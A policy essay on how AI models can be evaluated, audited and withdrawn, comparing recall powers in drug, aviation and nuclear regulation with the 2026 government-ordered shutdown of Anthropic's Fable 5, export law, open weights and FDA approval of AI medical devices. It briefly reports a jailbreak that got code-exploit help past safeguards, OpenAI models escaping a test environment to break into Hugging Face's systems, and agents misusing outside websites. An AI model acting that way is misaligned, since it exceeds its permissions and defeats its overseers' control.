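AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

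METR had much more access to Anthropic in 2026 than before. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, its non-public evidence consisted of existing company documents, written answers and interviews. For its October 2026 assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

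METR had the right to disclose Anthropic's heavy redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing information, so readers at least know that something was removed. In November a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, because that information could help other developers move faster. He accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

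Companies in other industries keep secrets from the public too. American law forbids the FDA to publish a drug company's trade secrets, and bank examiners' reports are confidential. But the officials who see those secrets can act on them. At Anthropic, the people who have seen the evidence can't compel the company to do anything, and a parliamentary committee that asked for it was turned down.

In September, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. The objection about authority still stands. The objection about closeness is serious, and METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has shown some independence since September. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in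 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a set range of work. The four publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

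| People inside the company | Who employs them | Legal power | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineers acting for the FAA | Boeing | They can withhold a finding that the aircraft needs | Very little |
| Bank examiners | Government | Their agency can order the bank to change | Very little |
| METR at Anthropic | A nonprofit | None | Its conclusions, without what Anthropic redacts |
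| OpenAI's four assessors | Outside organisations | None | Their findings, possibly redacted or delayed |

Funding for this work is growing quickly. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture's independence also needs scrutiny because the firm earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

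### Auditors by the end of the year

The US government has so far asked for outside checks without requiring them. In September 2026 it launched an accord with AI companies, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with the companies to regulating them. On December 3, officials and six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that by December 31 each company is to have both an outside auditor and an internal team monitoring the safety of its models. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance.

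Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies gave themselves four weeks to hire auditors, although the profession barely exists. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation under government-approved standards, rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. Without such rules, a company can choose its auditor much as Boeing chose the engineers who acted for the FAA before 2020, and the auditor, unlike those engineers, will have no power to withhold an approval.

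## Products that can be seized, grounded or recalled

Regulators sometimes approve a product that turns out to be dangerous, and some people sell products that no regulator has approved. The fifth condition is that the authority can find both kinds of product and stop their use. Carpenter and Ezell note that the power to take a drug off the market makes its approval reversible, at least in practice.

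A recall has to be very good before it can replace testing. Take again the drug that is equally likely to save 1,000 lives over ten years or to cause 800 deaths. Testing it for a year before approval had an expected gain of 450 lives. Suppose instead that the regulator approves it at once, learns the truth after a year, and then manages to stop a fraction f of its use if it is bad. The expected gain is

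½ × 1,000 − ½ × (80 + 720 × (1 − f)) = 100 + 360f.

This exceeds 450 only if f is above about 97%, so if the recall would miss a tenth of the drug's users, the regulator should insist on the trial.

### Four ways to stop a product

An authority can seize a product, suspend permission to use it, compel the maker to withdraw it, or cut off an input it needs. Officials can seize a product without anyone's consent, but they have to find every item. Suspensions and compulsory withdrawals cover many more items with less work, as long as users or makers obey. Cutting off an input can stop people who won't obey, if they have no other source for it.

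American drug law lets the government seize goods by suing the goods themselves. The Justice Department files a complaint, and federal marshals seize the goods. Anyone who claims to own them can defend them in court. If nobody does, or the owner loses, the court condemns the goods and usually has them destroyed. The cases are named after the goods, as in *United States v. Forty Barrels and Twenty Kegs of Coca-Cola*, which reached the Supreme Court in 1916. The FDA can also order a company to hold suspect drugs for up to 30 days while it decides whether to sue.

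The agency has an easier task at the border. It can refuse an import that merely "appears" to break the rules, and the importer then has to export or destroy the goods. If a company has a bad record, the agency can detain every shipment without examining it.

The FDA brings only a handful of seizure cases a year, because each deals with one batch in one place. It oversees thousands of recalls, most of which companies start themselves. The agency can order the recall of a medical device or a vaccine but has no general power to order the recall of an ordinary prescription drug. Companies rarely refuse a recall request, because the FDA could seize the product and warn the public, and because they need the agency's goodwill for their next drug. Companies can use lot numbers to trace a bad batch through wholesalers to pharmacies.

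A company that refuses to withdraw a product can delay its removal for years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on indirect evidence. A large trial found in 2019 that it didn't work. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, the maker asked for a hearing, and the approval ended in April 2023.

Aviation regulators rely mainly on suspending permission to fly. An airworthiness directive is a legally binding FAA order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. It specifies the aircraft covered, what the operator must do and the deadline, and nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. The FAA issues several hundred a year. Most require an inspection or a new part within a set number of flights or months. A few ground the whole type, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

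In November 2025 an MD-11 cargo jet lost an engine on take-off in Louisville and crashed. The two main American operators grounded their MD-11s three days later on the manufacturer's advice. The FAA made the grounding compulsory the next day and within another week extended it to the DC-10, an older aircraft of similar design. The operators had strong reasons to cooperate, and the agency could find each aircraft through its registration number, owner and maintenance log.

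The FAA's orders bind only American operators. When it grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 over battery fires, the order covered only United Airlines' six aircraft. The other 44 in service stopped flying because foreign airlines and regulators grounded them too.

The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, and the owner can't move it elsewhere. In March 1987 the agency closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for two years.

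### Weighing plutonium

Nuclear regulators also control an input. A company needs a licence to possess significant amounts of enriched uranium or plutonium, and it must keep accounts of them much as a bank keeps accounts of cash. At intervals the operator takes stock and calculates

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If every measurement were perfect, a nonzero result would mean a loss or a bookkeeping error. The calculation is fairly easy at a power reactor, because fuel comes in numbered assemblies that staff can count. Even so, in 2000 the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut found that it could not account for two spent fuel rods. The NRC fined the company $288,000.

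The method is much weaker where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures the annual balance with a standard error of 1% of that amount, or 80 kilograms. With a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if the loss is at least about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency considers 8 kilograms roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore take stock more than once a year and add cameras, seals and guards.

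### Where recalls fail

The authorities have all these powers over illicit drugs and still can't stop people from using them. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported seizing more than 60 million fake pills containing fentanyl in 2024, along with nearly 8,000 pounds of powder. Tens of thousands of Americans died that year after taking synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl. The DEA treats two milligrams as a potentially lethal dose, so a one-kilogram parcel of fentanyl holds 500,000 such doses, and neither the buyer nor the seller wants the authorities to find it.

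Cutting off an input has worked only for a time. In 2006 Congress restricted sales of pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that small American laboratories were using to make methamphetamine. Many of those laboratories closed, but Mexican producers took over the market. When Mexico restricted the same ingredient, they switched to a recipe that didn't need it.

Recalls can fail even for legal goods in ordinary shops. Pieter Cohen and colleagues bought 27 dietary supplements that were still on sale at least six months after an FDA recall between 2009 and 2012 for containing hidden drugs. They found in 2014 that 18 of the 27 still contained a banned drug, and that the manufacturers had kept making them. Online sales make recalled products harder to stop because they arrive in more packages than inspectors can open. In fiscal year 2024, about 1.36 billion parcels entered the United States under a low-value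 goods exemption that the government has since ended.

How easily an authority can withdraw a product depends much more on how many holders it has, whether they can copy it and whether they want to comply than on how dangerous it is. A reactor is far more dangerous than a diet pill, but shutting down a reactor is far easier than recalling the pills.

| Product | Who holds it | Can holders copy it? | Do holders want to comply? |
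|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | One operator per plant | No | Yes |
| Airliner type | Up to a few hundred airlines | No | Yes |
| Prescription drug | Pharmacies and patients | No | Nearly always |
| Illicit fentanyl | Millions of users and dealers | Users can't, chemists can | No |
| Hosted AI model | The developer and its cloud providers | Yes, but they keep it secret | Usually |
| Open-weight AI model | Anyone who downloaded it | Yes, perfectly | Some do |

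Recalls are less effective for products that users can copy, because anyone who keeps a copy can supply everybody else again. If 1,000 pharmacies each have a 99% chance of returning a bad drug, about 10 will keep it, and the recall will have removed nearly all the danger. But if 1,000 people hold a file and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

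### Switching off a hosted model

Most leading American AI companies keep their models' weights on servers they own or rent. Customers use the models over the internet, so a company can end everyone's access at once, as the US government made one company do in June 2026.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary, and after a 24-hour scramble the Commerce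 Department sent a letter.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the letter threatened criminal charges. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

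The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model (reported in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

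Anthropic later tested the claim on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones found the same software flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic produced this evidence in its own defence. If it is right, though, the shutdown removed very little capability, because one of those models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which an American order to Anthropic couldn't affect.

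On June 26 the government allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also stops more harmless programming requests than before. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the company had also agreed to security commitments.

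### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which Congress wrote mainly for things that cross borders. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the legal basis. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for some export, effective immediately. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

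Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count, but a Fable user receives only answers to questions, not the weights. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

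The department's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. In response, the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from the version of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes do this, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. Rozenshtein also raises the theory that particular answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is harder to see how it justifies a ban on all foreign use.

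In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover such use. No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, but dropped the case after the models came back, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records.

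### A blunt remedy

A hosted model is physically easy to withdraw. One letter stopped a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and did so faster than any airline could ground a fleet. The withdrawal also did less damage than a grounding might have, because customers could switch to an older model the same evening.

The government had much more trouble deciding when to use the power and how far. An airworthiness directive can require an inspection within 50 flights or forbid one kind of landing. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, from products that could kill to those unlikely to harm anyone. Nothing similar existed for jailbreaks. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little work an attacker has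 to do, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, but companies should not be the only ones setting a scale that decides when they must withdraw their products.

Rasser argues that the government lacked a trusted process for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate response, and he wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers. His argument holds even if the officials were right about the danger. Rozenshtein adds that the order could have kept the model from some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

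A shutdown also gives foreign customers a reason to look for suppliers whose services the US government can't shut off. Hsiao (2026) reported this reaction within days in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*. If many of these customers leave, the next American order will reach fewer users.

In July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Such a law would provide the clear authority that the June letter lacked. It would have to cover models still in testing, because OpenAI had not released one of the models involved in the Hugging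 Face incident, and an unreleased model cannot be recalled from the market.

### The European power to withdraw a model

In the European Union, *Article 93* of the AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. American officials lacked these intermediate steps in June.

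A company that ignores a Commission request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On September 11, 2026, after reports that OpenAI's agents had misused outside websites, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen judged a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described such incidents as the rules' first test.

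Withdrawing an American company's hosted model from Europe would mean blocking European customers. The model would keep running elsewhere, much as the FAA's order on the 787 covered only six aircraft. Some Europeans would get round the block by disguising their location. Most businesses wouldn't risk it, because they have contracts and auditors.

The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of an AI system, from recall, which aims to get it back from users or disable it. Once a model's weights are published, the Commission could partly limit further supply but could do almost nothing to retrieve or disable the copies users already have.

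### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer switch the model off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a fast home connection of one gigabit per second can copy it in a little over two hours.

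In 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta got some copies removed from well-known websites, but the model remained easy to find.

Removing an open-weight model from the main hosting sites and cloud services still reduces casual use and accidental harm, because most people download from the easiest source and most businesses won't run a model that the authorities have banned. It does little to stop a criminal who wanted the model because it was dangerous and who may have kept a copy.

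American export rules have mostly not restricted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that a January 2025 rule controlled the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that published weights were exempted because nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

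In the recall formula, f is close to 1 for a hosted model and may be close to 0 for the most dangerous users of a published one. A regulator willing to let a company release a hosted model now and correct mistakes later therefore has good reason to demand much more testing before the company publishes a model's weights.

### Chips and data centres

A copied model file is harmless until someone runs it, and running a large model requires chips that few companies can make. In September 2025 the policy institute FDD (2025) listed the chokepoints as chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and model know-how. The first three are physical goods, so customs officers can seize them and manufacturers can refuse to sell them.

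Controlling chips gives an authority far more power over training than over use. In the earlier calculation, training a frontier model in 100 days took about 145,000 chips. Running the trillion-parameter model takes about one terabyte of chip memory, which eight chips with 141 gigabytes each can supply. A control that made a huge training run impossible could easily miss eight chips.

In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, under 4% of what the training run needs but enough to run more than 600 copies of the finished model. Chips also have no equivalent of the accounts that nuclear operators keep, and no regulator inventories them each year after they are sold.

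Chip controls have slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, still produced highly competitive open-weight models, partly because developers found more efficient methods. Methamphetamine producers adapted similarly when they lost an ingredient. An article in Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. That time can be very useful to a regulator that is still learning how to test models, but delaying new models doesn't remove existing ones from use.

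Data centres are easier to control than loose chips because they can't move. A government can order one on its own territory to close, or tell a cloud company to cut off a customer. American law is less clear about foreigners who rent American chips over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* summarises the Commerce Department's opinions, issued from 2009 onward, that a cloud provider isn't the exporter of technology its customers create on its machines.

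### Stolen weights and foreign developers

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer can't switch off the stolen copy. A theft may be easier to deal with than a public release, since a government or gang that steals weights has reason to keep them to itself. But the authorities may not know a theft has happened. Nuclear accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the stock, but copying a file doesn't remove the original. Developers have to detect the copying itself, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave their servers.

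A government also has little power to compel a foreign developer with no staff or property in its territory. It can ban the developer's service from app stores and government computers, and threaten local companies that host the model. But if a foreign developer decides to publish its model's weights, no authority outside the developer's own country can stop it, and no authority anywhere can reverse the publication afterward.

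### Whether weights are speech

If published model weights can't be recalled, a regulator has to act before publication. That raises a First Amendment problem in the United States, where courts are especially hostile to rules that require official permission to publish.

The leading precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the State Department, citing export law, refused to let the mathematician Daniel Bernstein publish an encryption program and a paper about it. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were protected speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court decided to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

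Whether weights are like source code is in dispute. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody can read a billion numbers that way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech case against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, quite weak, although its contributors disagreed about the bill's merits. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expression and so have a claim to the strongest free-speech protection. A government would then need a compelling reason for any restriction and would have to draw it narrowly. The comparison with source code looks strained, because people mostly download weights to run them and learn little from looking at them. Still, a court could find that publishing them is part of scientific communication.

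Printable guns raised a similar question. In 2013 a group called Defense Distributed put the plans for a plastic pistol online, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days before the State Department had them taken down. The group sued. By 2021 the government was arguing in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) that the claims were moot because the department no longer regulated the export of such files. In this case, as in Bernstein's and Legion's, the government changed its rules or lifted its order during the lawsuit. American courts have therefore had few chances to decide how far export law can restrict digital files.

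Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must quickly either allow the film or go to court, the censor must prove that the film is unprotected, and a judge must rule promptly. The FDA already faces similar requirements when it seizes drugs, since it has to bring a case and win it. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic took effect immediately, gave no detailed reasons, and left it to the company or its customers to go to court.

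## How existing regulators approve products that contain AI

Central regulators have been approving some AI products for decades. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices goes back to 1995 and had 1,614 entries after an update on September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three quarters are for radiology. A typical product outlines a tumour on a scan, measures how well a heart pumps, or alerts a hospital's specialists to a possible stroke. Aviation and nuclear regulators have approved much less AI but have explained what evidence they want.

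### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Most medical devices reach the American market by an easier route than drugs do. Under a procedure called 510(k), a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. The company often doesn't need to run a trial in patients.

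*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Of these, 877 (97%) came through the 510(k) route. Another 22 used the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device on its own evidence. Only two went through premarket approval, the strictest route and the one most like drug approval.

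The FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company compares its device with a "predicate" already on the market, is faster than the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no predicate. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that among devices authorised in 2024, the median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo. About a third of the predicates were not on the FDA's list of AI devices, so a company can sometimes get software that learned from data cleared by comparing it with a product that didn't.

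The method relies on the record of earlier products, as aircraft certification does, but that record may contain little evidence. The predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, may itself have entered the market by comparison with a still older device, and perhaps nobody has tested any of them on patients. Small losses can also add up over successive comparisons. After five generations that each lose two percentage points of accuracy, a device is ten points less accurate than the original. Windecker and colleagues note that even a device its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate.

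### Locked and changing algorithms

A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. An adaptive one keeps learning in use, so it may read the same X-ray differently in June than in January. Companies mostly sell locked versions. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* attributes this in Europe largely to the cost and paperwork of the new assessment that an update can trigger.

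Locking an algorithm keeps it the same as the version the regulator approved, but its accuracy can still fall if, for example, a hospital buys a scanner whose images look slightly different or begins to treat older patients. The maker can retrain the model on newer data, but the ordinary American rules require a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that expects to retrain every few months could have an application pending almost constantly.

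In 2022 Congress gave companies another option, the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA approve a set of future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes the plan's three parts. The company lists the changes it intends to make. It writes a protocol for each one, covering the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and how it will update customers' software. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

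Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again. If the company departs from the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

### A change plan at work

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. If a tube ends up in the lung instead of the stomach, feeding the patient through it could be fatal. The software moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the company to retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and to make the software work with more types of X-ray machine.

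The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original software catches 85% of misplaced tubes and the company wants to reach 90%. Suppose also that the plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 85%. The company retrains the model and tests it on X-rays not used to develop it, preferably from other hospitals. If the model catches 360 of 400 misplaced tubes, the interval runs from about 87% to 93%, and the update passes. If it catches 90 of 100, the rate is the same but the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, and the update fails.

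A sensible plan would also limit false alarms, because software could catch every misplaced tube by flagging every X-ray. For new machines, the test is whether the software's accuracy on them is statistically equivalent to its accuracy on the old ones. The company then changes the label and records what it did.

Now suppose the company uses the same images to train the model to spot a collapsed lung, and it does this just as accurately. The company needs a new application, because the plan didn't mention collapsed lungs. Other examples from the guidance show where the FDA draws the line:

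| Product | Change | New application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube software | Catches more misplaced tubes | No | The plan listed the change and the software passed its tests |
| Feeding-tube software | Also detects collapsed lungs | Yes | The plan didn't list it |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Runs on two more smartphones | No | The cameras met the plan's specifications and accuracy held up |
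| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Patients use it themselves | Yes | New users bring risks that the plan didn't address |
| Ventilator software | Retrained for a group of patients named in the plan | Yes | The company checked it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The plan also has to prevent small losses from adding up. In an example about software that monitors intensive-care patients, the company may reduce false alarms as long as the software's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the margin were three percentage points and each update were compared with the previous version, five updates could lose 15 points in all. Because every update is compared with the original, the total loss can't exceed three. Similarly, Congress requires that a competitor using such a device as its predicate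 must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan.

The plan for Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans, allowed a bigger change than retraining. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version caught 37 of the 83 and the old one caught 34. The plan required evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse. The new version easily met that requirement, but the study didn't show that it was better.

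The margin looks generous, since ten points is about a quarter of the cases the first version caught. Some of the researchers work for the company. The team reused the patients from the first version's main study, which makes the comparison more precise but would be a problem if the company tried many versions on those patients and kept the best.

Few companies have used change plans so far. Almarie and colleagues found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had one, although the final guidance came out only that December. The plans cover only changes that a company can foresee when it applies. This suits software with one job, because its maker mostly wants it to do that job better.

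### What is known about the approved devices

Windecker and colleagues found that 505 of the 903 devices (56%) had a reported clinical study at the time of authorisation. For 218 (24%), the public summary stated that there was none, and for the rest it didn't specify. Most of the studies whose design was reported used existing records. Only 41 followed patients forward without randomising them, and 12 were randomised trials.

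The studies also tend to be small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023, found a median sample size of 300 among the summaries that reported one. By the rule of three, a fault that never appears among 300 patients could still affect one in 100.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a stricter test by looking for registered trials linked to each device. They found trials for 34 devices. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. The count is probably too low, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, and Windecker and colleagues had found 53 forward-looking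 or randomised studies among fewer devices.

Not every device needs such a trial. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber as accurately as a specialist does, doctors already know how to use the measurement. A trial matters more for software that changes which patients get treated, because an accurate warning is useless if it comes too late or if staff ignore it. Abulibdeh and colleagues also cite a sepsis warning system from the company Epic, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. But Epic's system hadn't gone through FDA clearance, so its failure is a better reason to regulate more software than to distrust software the FDA has cleared.

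Recalls give some evidence of what happens after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance.

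A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes that last result look less certain. It found that companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but also 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that were software alone. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated the chance of a recall within a year, for a typical radiology device with no reported problems, at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them.

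A low rate of product recalls doesn't prove that the products are safe. If software fails to flag a faint tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and perhaps nobody will ever connect the delayed diagnosis to the software.

### Chatbots that people use as doctors

American law counts software as a medical device if it is intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the intention is judged mostly by what the company claims. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, but that its new health service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A company can therefore avoid the approval process by disclaiming a use, even if millions of its customers use the product that way.

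As of September 2026, no device on the US FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices used generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA doesn't publish the applications it is considering, so outsiders can't tell how much of this is due to refusals and how much to companies not applying. The agency says in its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* that it wants to identify devices that use language models in a future update, and it asks companies to mention such models in their public summaries.

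The 510(k) procedure is poorly suited to a chatbot that answers any medical question. Such a chatbot has no obvious predicate, the already marketed device to which a new one is compared. Testing would have to cover every complaint a patient might describe, in whatever words the patient chose. The underlying model might also be out of date before the review ended, since Anthropic replaced one leading model in about half the time a median 510(k) review takes.

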